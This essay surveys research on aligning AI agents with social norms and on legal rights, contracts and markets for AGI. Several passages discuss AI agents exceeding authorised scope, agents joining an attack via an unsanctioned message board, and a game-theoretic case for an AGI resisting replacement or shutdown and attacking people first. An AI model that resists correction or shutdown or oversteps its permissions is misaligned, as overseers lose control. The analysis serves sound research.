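The abstract of Hadfield's talk *Alignment is social*, given at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists three suggestions. One is to build "normatively competent" agents, which could enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts. She wants them to attend especially to what people punish. Everyone in an office might eat lunch at noon out of habit, but eating at noon is a norm if they scold a colleague who eats at eleven.

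She also proposes using reinforcement learning to train models to justify their conduct in ways that stand up in debate. She follows the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think reasoning evolved so that people could justify themselves to others and criticise others' justifications. Communities have their own standards for justification. A lawyer, for instance, has to show that her argument is consistent with earlier judgments or explain why it departs from them. But a model trained this way may learn to make good excuses. Mercier and Sperber think people's first reasons are usually self-serving and improve only under criticism, so the debate would need critics as capable as the model.

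She also suggests having juries of ordinary people judge whether a model behaved acceptably. A jury can hear about the circumstances, which a rater comparing two answers often doesn't know. But juries are slow, and an agent may act thousands of times a day, so the agent would have to treat a few verdicts as precedents and apply them to new cases itself.

### A colleague's mail

Suppose Tom asks his firm's AI assistant to open a message in Priya's mailbox. The message contains a supplier's delivery date, which Tom needs by five o'clock to save an order. Priya is on a flight and can't answer. The assistant is able to read her mail, but nobody has told it whether it's allowed to.

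Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, would have the assistant consider what is appropriate in that office. They define a sanction as anything people say or do to show social approval or disapproval, and a norm as conduct encouraged by a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctions. In their model, people decide what to do largely by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. People often can't state the norm they are following, such as how close to stand to someone. In most offices people would be indignant if the assistant opened Priya's mail, so it should leave the message alone. In a shop where two partners share an inbox, nobody would mind if the assistant opened a message addressed to one of them.

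Leibo and colleagues doubt that any single standard suits every setting, since swearing may be acceptable from a comedy writer's assistant but not from a kindergarten teacher's. They also reject the idea that aligning AI means discovering underlying values that everyone shares. In their view, societies hold together despite lasting disagreement because they have norms, courts and legislatures for managing conflict.

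In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a person's preferences are a poor target because they change over time and may be wrong to act on. Even the raters who help train models mostly judge whether an answer is good *as an assistant's answer*, rather than report what they want for themselves. A general-purpose assistant should therefore meet the standards of a good assistant, which they think society should negotiate. A good assistant helps its user but also respects other people's values, so it would probably ask the supplier for the date rather than open Priya's mailbox.

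Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, ask what Tom and Priya would agree to if they could negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time. They treat a rule such as "don't read other people's mail" as a cheap approximation to agreements of this kind. An assistant should follow the rule in ordinary cases and simulate the negotiation when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. In one version of the theory, the value of an outcome $x$ for $N$ people is the product of their gains, compared with what each would have without an agreement:

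$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

The assistant chooses whichever method has the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using it. Suppose Tom would gain 8 if the assistant opened the message. There is an even chance that Priya would gain 2, because the order earns her a bonus, and an even chance that she would lose by it, because her mailbox contains something private. Following the rule gains nothing. If simulating the negotiation costs 1 and correctly reveals which case it is, its expected value is

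$$0.5 \times (8 \times 2) - 1 = 7$$

so it is well worth doing. If Tom would gain only 1, the value falls to zero and the assistant may as well follow the rule. The weak point is the assumption that the simulation gives the right answer. A simulated Priya knows only what the assistant already knows about the real one.

In *How could we make a social robot?*, the psychologist Nick Chater (2023) describes a related idea, virtual bargaining. He argues that people constantly act on agreements they have never made, because each can tell what they would agree to if they discussed it. In an experiment by Jennifer Misyak and colleagues, a sender saw which of three boxes held bananas and which held scorpions, and could put a token on one box. A receiver then decided which boxes to open. When there was one banana, senders marked its box. When there were two bananas and one scorpion, they typically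 switched at once to marking the scorpion's box, and receivers opened the other two. The token's meaning reversed without discussion, even though players had new partners in every round.

Senders did this much less often when they knew the receiver was unaware that there were two bananas. A virtual bargain has to rest on common knowledge, which is what both sides know and know the other knows. If the whole team has been talking about the five o'clock deadline, Priya might expect someone to look for the date in her mail, and might even be annoyed if nobody did.

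Two changes to the story bring out where the accounts differ. The answers in the table are inferred from the theories.

| Account | Everyone in the office reads junior staff's mail, and Priya, who is junior, hates it | Only Tom and the assistant know how urgent the order is |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | Open it, because colleagues accept this | Leave it, because colleagues would object |
| The good assistant | Leave it, because Priya's values count too | Leave it and ask the supplier |
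| Resource-rational contractualism | Leave it, unless she would gain overall | Open it if she would gain |
| Virtual bargaining | Perhaps open it, if someone of her status would give way | Leave it, because she couldn't have foreseen the agreement |

Appropriateness works poorly in the first case because it gives so little weight to Priya's own objection. In the second case, Chater's restriction to common knowledge seems wiser than Levine's ideal of perfect information, because Priya will return to find her mail opened and have only the assistant's word that she would have agreed.

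### Testing language models on rules

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models can apply their method, using 240 stories about AI agents. In one story, an agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't reach. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a familiar rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. In the 120 easy cases, it would do more harm and benefit only the rule-breaker. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, answered under different instructions.

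All the models did almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard cases, they did badly when told to apply simple rules and almost perfectly when told to simulate a negotiation, but simulation took the most text. When told to choose a method first, they usually applied the rule in easy cases and more often simulated a negotiation in hard ones. This took somewhat less text than always simulating, but was somewhat less accurate.

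These results show that models can follow the method on request, but not that people would accept the answers it gives. The researchers marked the answers by mutual benefit, the same standard the negotiation instructions had told the models to use. The answer marked correct was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. The stories also relied on widely known rules, such as leaving other people's property alone, so they didn't test whether a model can discover a local norm.

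Hadfield's laboratory has been working on that harder test. The researchers place language-model agents in established groups and compare agents told to notice what the group punishes with agents not given that instruction. Some groups have arbitrary rules that a newcomer couldn't guess from general knowledge. Hadfield gave no results in her 2025 talk and said it was an open question whether agents need such instructions.

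### Why pointless rules may help

Arbitrary rules can help a newcomer learn whether a group enforces its rules at all. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) calls them "silly rules", as opposed to important rules, which directly affect people's welfare. It presents a mathematical model in which groups with more silly rules do better, as long as the rules impose no burden. A newcomer to Tom's office might wait years to see how people react when someone reads another person's mail. But if the office also has a rule against borrowing another person's mug, she will soon see whether people there enforce their rules.

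Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied the effect in simulated agents that learned everything by trial and error. The agents moved around a grid eating berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point for each later berry. The long delay made it hard to learn which berry was responsible.

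In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others, and any of them could then hit it with a "punishing beam". This cost the offender 35 points and earned the punisher 15. Hitting an innocent agent cost the punisher 20. If $q$ is the probability that the target is an offender, punishing pays only when

$$15q - 20(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \tfrac{4}{7}$$

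So an agent had to identify offenders correctly more than 57% of the time before punishing was worth its while.

The taboo helped agents avoid the poison. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, helped further. Agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. This makes sense because a second taboo would double the number of offences if agents chose berries at random. Agents therefore had more chances to practise punishing, and the skill was the same for both berries.

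The researchers had built the taboos into the simulated world and rewarded agents for enforcing them. The experiment therefore doesn't explain how a group comes to agree on a rule, or why anyone would enforce one when doing so leaves them worse off. But it does suggest that an efficient machine could make a mistake by ignoring rules that serve no purpose. If an assistant ignored the rule about mugs, newcomers would find it harder to tell how seriously the office takes its other rules.

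### Knowing a norm and keeping it

Hadfield defines normative reasoning as reasoning that predicts how a community will classify conduct, and such predictions are as useful to a confidence trickster evading a norm as to someone following it. Punishment was the only reason the berry-eating agents had to obey the silly rule, so an agent that could eat the harmless taboo berry unseen would have had no reason to hold back. When no other berry was nearby, eating the taboo one gained 4 points and risked losing 35, so it was worthwhile unless the chance of punishment was above 4/35, or about 11%.

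Hadfield discusses a robot trained to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its training concerned vases. A human worker on the same terms walks round it, since she can imagine having to pay for it, losing her job or looking like an idiot. Leibo and colleagues think that language models have largely solved this sort of problem. A model can already distinguish, for example, a stray phone, which probably belongs to someone, from a sweet wrapper, which probably doesn't. They therefore expected models to fail by forgetting a role rather than by ignoring side effects.

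That now looks too optimistic. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Some of those failures may have been misunderstandings, but a model that advanced could presumably have explained what "authorised" means, so more knowledge of norms might not have helped much.

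It also gives a reason to be cautious about simulated consent. An agent that may break a rule whenever it calculates that the people affected would agree can find a justification for exceeding almost any permission. It would be safer to allow such exceptions only for small, reversible acts that the agent reports at once, and to have it ask someone in authority about the rest. Levine and colleagues also recommend real negotiation in some new situations, but they don't specify exactly when.

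Researchers could test whether an agent follows the local rules it knows by asking it to state a rule, then checking whether it keeps that rule when it has reason to think nobody will find out. An agent that passed only the first test would be normatively competent in Hadfield's sense but still untrustworthy.

Sanctions can close some of the gap, but like a bargain between rough equals, they work only while people have the power to retrain a model, restrict its access or switch it off.

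### When a community's norms are bad

Leibo and colleagues cite research by Linda Babcock and others on necessary but unrewarding tasks at work. Women volunteer for these tasks more often than men, and coworkers ask them more often. An AI assistant that has learned from past meetings who usually takes the minutes will tend to ask a woman, and everyone present may find this appropriate. Leibo and colleagues accept that what is appropriate may be unjust, and mention that people once considered slavery appropriate.

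When Hadfield was asked about terrible communities and value systems, she answered, "that's the human problem." She thinks it would be undemocratic for researchers to decide which values are good and build them into machines. This is a fair objection to letting a few engineers choose, but machines could make the human problem worse. Bad norms often weaken because people stop bothering to enforce them, and an assistant that enforced every norm it detected would keep them from weakening this way.

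Contractualists can object to a bad norm on behalf of whoever loses by it. However, the version that multiplies gains measures them from what each person would have without an agreement, which favours the strong. Suppose two people are dividing 10 points and would both get nothing if they failed to agree. The product of their gains is largest when each gets 5. If one of them could get 6 elsewhere, and the other's share is $x$, the product becomes

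$$x\,\big((10 - x) - 6\big) = x(4 - x)$$

This is largest at $x = 2$, so the weaker person gets 2 and the stronger gets 8. If an AGI could get 9 on its own, the same method would leave its human partner with half a point.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that mutual benefit may not be enough. They suggest that a fair agreement may require a fair starting position for bargaining, or standards nobody could reasonably reject. Either would improve the result, but an agent couldn't learn what is fair or reasonable just by watching what a community punishes.

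### Norms among agents

An agent that learns norms from those around it may be surrounded mostly by other agents. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents, which were meant to work in isolation, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that hundreds had joined a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Joining an attack because others have joined counts as following a norm only if the agents also treat refusing as wrong, for example by criticising or excluding those who stay out. An agent that was good at fitting in could learn either to join or to condemn refusal from the agents around it. In the berry experiment, punishment worked as well for a pointless taboo as for a useful one, so it could plausibly support a harmful practice too.

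Hadfield wants agents to follow human institutions, and points out that this doesn't require letting them vote or serve on juries. An audience member worried that institutions would drift from what people want as AI agents took over running them. Hadfield's distinction between following institutions and taking part in them helps only if agents keep treating human disapproval as authoritative when most of the approval and disapproval they meet comes from other machines. Agents couldn't learn whose disapproval should count just by observing who punishes whom, so developers would have to decide that in advance.

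### Written constitutions

Some developers write down how they want a model to behave. Levine and colleagues describe a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model answers a question, criticises its answer in the light of a written constitution, and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised answers, then reward it using further judgements based on the same document. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 focuses mainly on character, explaining the values and judgement the company hopes Claude will have, and relies less on fixed rules.

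Hadfield objects that a constitution means little without institutions to interpret it. A phrase like "due process" is useful in law because courts have procedures for admitting evidence, hearing arguments and resolving disagreements between judges. She also complained in 2025 that any constitution behind Claude was secret. Anthropic has partly answered that complaint by publishing the text, which anyone can now criticise, but the company still decides what goes in it and how to use it in training.

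A defender of constitutions can reply that an agent keeps its character even where the institutions are bad or nobody is watching. If Tom's assistant cares about Priya's privacy, it will leave her mail alone at three in the morning, and it will hesitate to read junior employees' mail even if the whole office does. Hadfield could answer that people get their characters largely from communities that correct them, and that someone outside the company needs to notice when the company's training has failed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more favorable to constitutional training. They regard it as a step towards training models on explicit standards for assistants, though they want society to negotiate those standards.

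The two approaches complement each other. An agent can learn a community's norms without having a reason to keep them, and character training is meant to give it one. But no company can write down the customs of every office, so even an assistant that cares about Priya's privacy has to learn from her and her colleagues what she would consider private.

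## Rights, contracts and markets for AGI

Courts, elections and markets work even among strangers who share no customs and may not care about one another, which is a reason to consider them for governing an AGI whose character is uncertain. But people built these institutions for members like themselves, and an AGI may differ from people in several ways.

| What institutions assume | Where it matters | How an AGI may differ |
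|---|---|---|
| Each person has one body | A voter can't be in two polling stations, and a prisoner can't also be at home | It can run as many copies at once, in several countries |
| Everyone has had a childhood | People get the vote and the right to sign contracts after years in which others could correct them | It can start work fully trained on the day of its release |
| Everyone dies | Heirs divide fortunes, and judges appointed for life eventually leave | It lasts as long as someone stores it |
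| People act at similar speeds | Notice periods and appeals give everyone time to respond | It may do years of work in a week |
| People need what others can supply | Employers need workers, and workers need wages | It may need little except computer chips and electricity |

An agent that works 100 times as fast as a person can do nearly four years of human work in a 14-day period for objections. If it also never dies, $1,000 it invests at 5% annual compound interest will grow to about $17 million in 200 years.

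The law already governs corporations, which have no body, childhood or natural death, but they act through people who have all three. A director can go to prison, and a clerk can refuse to shred files. A corporation run entirely by an AGI would lack these checks, so it might be much harder to control by law.

Trust also depends on bodies. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Intelligence is not Enough*, imagine a patient, Miss Parker, who consults a machine doctor through her home computer. A reassuring man in his fifties appears on the screen and tells her she will be well within two days. The next day she feels worse and calls again, and a grinning chimpanzee with a stethoscope claims to be the same doctor. She can't tell whether anything she learned about yesterday's doctor applies to this one. Ronald and Sipper suggest putting such a machine in a sealed box with a lamp that turns green when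 the right program is running, but have no solution for machines on a network.

### One agent with 10,000 votes

Suppose a town of 1,000 citizens lets AI agents vote, and one agent runs as 10,000 copies. If every copy has a vote, the agent has 10,000 of the 11,000 votes and wins every ballot, even if all the citizens vote against it.

| Voting rule | Agent's share with 10,000 copies | Agent's share with 20,000 copies | Main difficulty |
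|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 90.9% | 95.2% | Whoever can afford the most computers wins |
| One vote per agent | 0.1% | 0.1% | Someone must decide when copies have become separate agents |
| A fifth of the total vote for all AI agents together | 20% | 20% | The figure is arbitrary, and a second agent would have to outnumber the first to have any influence |
| No votes for AI agents | 0% | 0% | If agents have interests that matter, nobody represents them |

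The rule of one vote per agent, which seems natural, is hard to apply to agents that can be copied. Two copies that have spent five years in different jobs may disagree as much as two sisters do, which is a reason to give each a vote. But if a town does so, an agent can gain votes by sending its copies out to different jobs. Having children is a very slow way to gain votes because each child must wait eighteen years to vote, and the town could make new agents wait too.

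Copying would also strain public payments. If the town guarantees every resident $1,000 a month and a copy costs $10 a month to run, making copies is profitable until the payment falls to $10, which no human can live on. The town would have to limit copying, or require anyone who makes a copy to provide for it.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss problems of this kind in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), but they are more hopeful about wealth. They point out that, even if digital minds got far more happiness than people do from the same resources, leaving people 0.01% of them would take almost nothing from the digital minds and could still make people very rich. If the economy became a million times larger, 0.01% of it would be 100 times today's economy. Growth would not make up for a small share of the votes, so people with 0.01% of them would lose every election, however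 rich they were.

### Fines, prison and reputation

Ronald and Sipper note that people can be punished for wrongdoing because they want to live, stay free and be well thought of. They ask whether anyone could devise a virtual prison for a machine that doesn't share these wishes, a problem that is harder if the machine can be copied.

Suppose a fraud earns 100 and courts detect one fraud in ten. A fine has to be more than 1,000 to make fraud unprofitable on average. But if one copy of an AGI commits the fraud, sends the money to other copies and keeps only 50 in its own account, the court can collect no more than 50 from it, and the average penalty is at most 5. A court could prevent this by making all the copies liable for what any one of them does.

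Prison takes years out of a limited life and stops the prisoner from offending in the meantime. Suppose an AGI running as 10,000 copies commits fraud. If a court paused one copy, the others could carry on its work. Pausing all of them would stop the fraud, but an agent paused for ten years might resume as if no time had passed, having lost only what it could have done in those years. A week's pause might therefore be a harsher punishment for an agent bidding for a contract that closes on Friday than a decade's pause would be for an agent with no deadlines. It is also unclear which copies are guilty, because a copy made the day after the fraud would remember committing it, while one made the day before would know nothing about it.

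A court could instead order the developer to retrain the agent to stop committing fraud. If this worked, it would be better than prison. But someone able to edit the agent could also erase its memory of the fraud before the trial, then claim that the guilty agent no longer existed.

Copying helps an agent escape punishment only if others can't recognise the copies. A bad reputation doesn't hurt an agent that can return under another name, as dishonest builders do when they close one company and open another. But if customers know that 10,000 copies are the same agent, dishonesty by one copy could lead the other 9,999 to lose customers. Reputation would then deter the agent more than it deters people, who have far fewer jobs to lose.

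### The law in late 2026

Courts don't yet have to decide how to punish an AI system, because the law holds people and organisations responsible. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that under current law an AI system, however capable, has no rights or duties and is the property of its creator. American laws on electronic transactions allow software to make contracts, but these bind the person or company using the software.

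Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, animals, plants, bodies of water or the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying.

Lawmakers and courts have also tried to stop companies from blaming their machines. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. New European Union rules on defective products, which member states must adopt by December 2026, expressly cover software.

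Even if the law banned AI personhood, an AI system might gain much of the practical power of a legal person by controlling a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company statutes would let someone set up a limited liability company, put a program in charge of it, and then withdraw. The company would own property and sign contracts, and the program would make its decisions. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this.

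### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein think that leaving AGIs without rights endangers people. They consider moderately powerful systems that could win or lose a conflict with humanity and whose goals differ somewhat from their owners'. If an AGI's goals overlap by 40% with those of the company that owns it, the company would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AGI can't achieve its goals if the company replaces it, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the government would side with the company, so the AGI has a reason to disable them too.

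"Attack" is a broad term here. For people it includes shutting the AGI down or retraining it, and for the AGI it includes anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein give these illustrative payoffs:

| | The AGI attacks | The AGI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AGI 0 |
| **People leave the AGI alone** | People 0, AGI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

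If people attack, the AGI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. So whatever people do, the AGI does better by attacking, and the same is true for people. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. A limited attack would invite a counterattack, so each side also has a reason to strike hard and early. Threatening to punish the AGI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

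These numbers are assumptions, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible. If a successful attack on an unprepared opponent were worth only 2,500, for example, neither side would gain by attacking while the other stayed peaceful. So their argument is better evidence that present law could lead to conflict than that it probably will.

An obvious remedy is to give AGIs a right not to be deleted or needlessly retrained. People could still make an AGI work almost entirely for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. Suppose an obedient AGI then gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AGI does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and people do better by using it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AGI more than 1,000 and still keep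 more than 3,000. Every improvement in the AGI's treatment also leaves people with less, so the AGI has reason to doubt that they will keep their promise.

### Replacing conflict with trade

Contracts are more promising because both sides gain from them. Suppose an AGI agrees to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without a court, whichever side receives its part first does best by giving nothing in return, so neither side risks a deal. If a court makes whoever breaks the deal pay damages, both sides do better by keeping it. Salib and Goldstein assign each side a payoff of 3 from such a trade.

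No court could enforce an agreement not to destroy humanity, because no court would survive a breach. An ordinary court could, however, enforce the sale of a vaccine design. The AGI would also need property rights, or people could confiscate the computing time it had earned. It would need the right to sue for damage too, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

A successful attack yields far more than a single trade but ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade would give both sides a lasting reason for peace.

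This conclusion depends on how much the two sides value the future. If each trade is worth $\delta$ times as much to them as the one before, with $\delta$ below 1, endless trade is worth

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

This exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting would generally just mean more trades are needed. But if each trade is worth 1% less than the last, endless trade is worth only 300, so no number of trades would be enough. The condition is easier to meet if the two sides trade every day, because a loss of 0.06% a day is about 20% a year, and many investors discount the future by less than that.

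Past profits also give an AGI no reason to remain peaceful, since it could presumably keep them after an attack. The model does not reflect this because it assumes that an attack replaces everything a side has earned from trade. In reality, peace lasts only if future trades are always worth more than an attack. Trade must therefore also have no known end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack just before it.

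Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other, because an attack is still the best response to an attack. Let $V$ be the total value of future trade to one side, and $q$ the probability that the other side attacks at once. Trading is better only if

$$V(1-q) > 1{,}000\,q + 5{,}000\,(1-q)$$

If $V$ is 5,001, even a 0.1% risk of attack makes trading the worse choice. If $V$ is 6,000, trading is better as long as the risk is below 50%, and if $V$ is 10,000, as long as it is below 83%. Salib and Goldstein think granting AGIs legal rights would help, because it would signal to them that people intended to trade.

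They also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But these traders had similar needs and abilities, so these findings are weak evidence about whether trade would restrain an AGI much stronger than the people it traded with.

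### When people have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell even if an AGI were better than them at everything. They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice is twice as fast. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns.

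An AGI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time, but it may run short of chips. If an hour spent maintaining its own servers uses chips that could earn it $500 elsewhere, it can afford to pay a person up to $500 for the work. If chips become so plentiful that the same hour of computing could earn only $2, it won't pay a person more than $2. Comparative advantage can therefore guarantee that a trade benefits both sides without guaranteeing the person a living wage.

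Salib and Goldstein admit that trade would fail if AGIs were short of something people need to survive. People can live without advanced chips, but not without energy. An AGI short of energy would do better to take the power stations than to hire people, who use electricity and food.

They propose three ways to delay this. The law could make AGIs' rights conditional on duties, such as not improving themselves without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. People could learn skills that complement what AGIs do. They could also keep the power to make an attack harmful to the AGIs that launch it, perhaps with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AGIs the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They make no strong recommendation about voting rights,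 but point out that foreign companies can enforce contracts without being able to vote.

They think these rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because without them a moderately powerful AGI would attack anyway. This conclusion depends on the payoffs they chose. If an AGI without rights would probably have stayed peaceful, giving it money could help it become strong enough to attack. The proposal therefore needs the duties as well, and a government that can still enforce them.

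### Ships, rivers and registered agents

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues also think some AI systems should have legal personhood, but mainly so that someone can be held to account. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies put together to solve practical problems. On this view, an AI agent could be liable for damage without having a vote, or sign contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

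Their main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides abroad behind a series of companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the people harmed. The Whanganui River in New Zealand is an example of personhood used for protection. It became a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle by local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor and have duties to care for it.

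Leibo and colleagues apply the example of the ship to an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victims have nobody to sue. A rule that every agent must have a human owner wouldn't help, because this agent had one. They suggest requiring agents to have capital or insurance. Similarly, Roman law let slave owners set aside a fund for a slave's business and limited the owner's liability to that fund.

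But seizing a ship hurts its owner because there is only one of it, whereas seizing one copy of a program may do its owner no harm. Leibo and colleagues therefore want agents to have registered identities, and cite a similar proposal by Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). A court would seize an agent's registration, which is its permission to do business, much as medieval courts withdrew the law's protection from outlaws. Other agents would then refuse to deal with it. This could work where banks and the companies that run large models check the register. It would work less well against an agent that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers and deals with people who don't care whether it is registered.

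Registration also has to deal with copies. Leibo and colleagues describe two kinds of system. In an individualist one, each agent has a permanent identity and answers for its own conduct. In a relational one, an agent can do business only as part of a network of supervisors, colleagues and organisations, who share the penalty for its misconduct. If an agent that handles a firm's invoices committed fraud, its supervisor would face closer monitoring and the firm would lose some of its reputation. Any agent created from it would need a new supervisor willing to take the risk. The relational system seems better suited to agents that can be copied, because a copy can get a new name much more easily than it can find someone to vouch for it. It would also give others a reason to correct agents, which is part of what people gain from social embeddedness.

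Leibo and colleagues ask which rights and duties it is useful to give an agent, rather than what the agent really is. This is sensible when deciding who should pay for a damaged cargo, but it works less well if an agent can suffer, because people may find it useful to ignore its suffering. As with the relational view of moral status, the agent's protection would depend on what people wanted.

### Markets made of agents

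Agents already buy computing time and services for people. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask how closely markets of such agents should connect to the human economy. If agents trade among themselves in credits that can't be spent elsewhere, a crash in their market need not affect anyone's savings. But agents couldn't use those credits to book someone a train ticket. They expect that, without deliberate design, the two economies will become closely connected and people will face some of the risks.

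They also suggest using auctions to share scarce resources fairly. If each person starts with the same number of credits for their agent to spend, no one can outbid everyone else just by being rich. But the credits have to go to people, not agents. Otherwise, someone could run 10,000 copies of an agent and win the auction, just as the copied agent won the town's elections. Even with equal credits, people whose agents are better at bargaining would still get better deals.

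In another paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI may first appear as a network of agents rather than as one system. One agent might read company accounts, another run forecasts and a third write reports, and together they could do work that none could do alone. Testing each agent by itself would then not be enough, and a court could not easily decide which agent to punish. The paper therefore proposes regulating the market, with records that investigators can check, reputations that follow agents from job to job, and limits on which agents can trade outside it. People already regulate banks this way, since banks' separate decisions can cause a crisis that no single bank intended. But bank regulators have often noticed problems only after a crisis, and a market of agents might fail much faster.

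### Obeying the law without being a person

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. They worry about AI "henchmen", agents so loyal that they would commit crimes for their users. A person planning a fraud usually needs accomplices, who may refuse or talk to the police, whereas an obedient agent would do neither. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to train agents to refuse illegal instructions, especially in government and other high-stakes settings. They note that language models can read and apply ordinary legal texts, so programmers no longer need to translate laws into code.

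Salib and Goldstein point out that this relies on training agents to be motivated to obey, while their own proposal gives agents something to lose if they disobey. An agent that already wants to obey the law doesn't need to fear a fine, so the problems with punishing copies matter much less. But the training has to succeed, and Salib and Goldstein ask what to do if it fails. An agent may understand a law and still break it, as with informal norms.

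O'Keefe's proposal also depends on the quality of the law. An agent that always obeyed the law would have returned escaped slaves to their owners when required to, and a government that controlled the legislature could legalize most of what it wanted. O'Keefe and colleagues include basic constitutional rules among the laws that agents should follow, which would help in a country whose constitution protects people's rights. It would be reasonable to combine the two proposals by training agents to obey the law and also making it against their interests to break it.

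### When institutions no longer need people

All of these proposals assume that institutions will go on serving people if AI systems behave well enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, questions this. It argues that people could lose their influence over society through many small changes, without any AI system attacking them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments, companies and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, spending and cooperation.
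2. AI could increasingly supply what these institutions need from people.
3. Competition favours institutions that replace people when AI is cheaper or better.
4. Therefore institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people would find it harder to make them do so.

For example, a government that relies on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and employed, and a general strike can bring it to a halt. A government that got most of its revenue from data centres would have much less to fear from a strike. Dictators also depend on people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 members of an elite Soviet unit refused an order to storm the Russian parliament building, which obedient machines would have followed, and the attempted coup collapsed.

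*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from AI replacing workers to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It classes the danger as unintentional and spread across many systems, so people could not rely on any single event to know when to act. Much of the remedy would have to come from managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

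This is a serious problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because peaceful trade could produce the same result. Suppose AGIs own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while people's grows by 3%. After 30 years AGIs own about half of all wealth, and after 45 years about 91%. People are then nearly four times as rich as at the start, and every trade may have left them better off. But their share of wealth has fallen from 99% to 9%, and much of their influence may have gone with it. Salib and Goldstein's model is about avoiding war, so it doesn't count this as a loss.

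People might respond before things went so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Millions of people losing their jobs would still have votes, and might use them to stop or slow the change. However, they would have to agree on what was wrong while many of them were still benefiting from cheaper goods and better medicine.

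Political influence can also come from sources other than economic usefulness. Retired people in many democracies have generous pensions because they vote, even though employers no longer need them. But younger people support pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves, and AGIs would have no such reason to support humans. The example therefore shows that rights can outlast usefulness among people who share a future, but not that human rights would do so in a society with AGIs.

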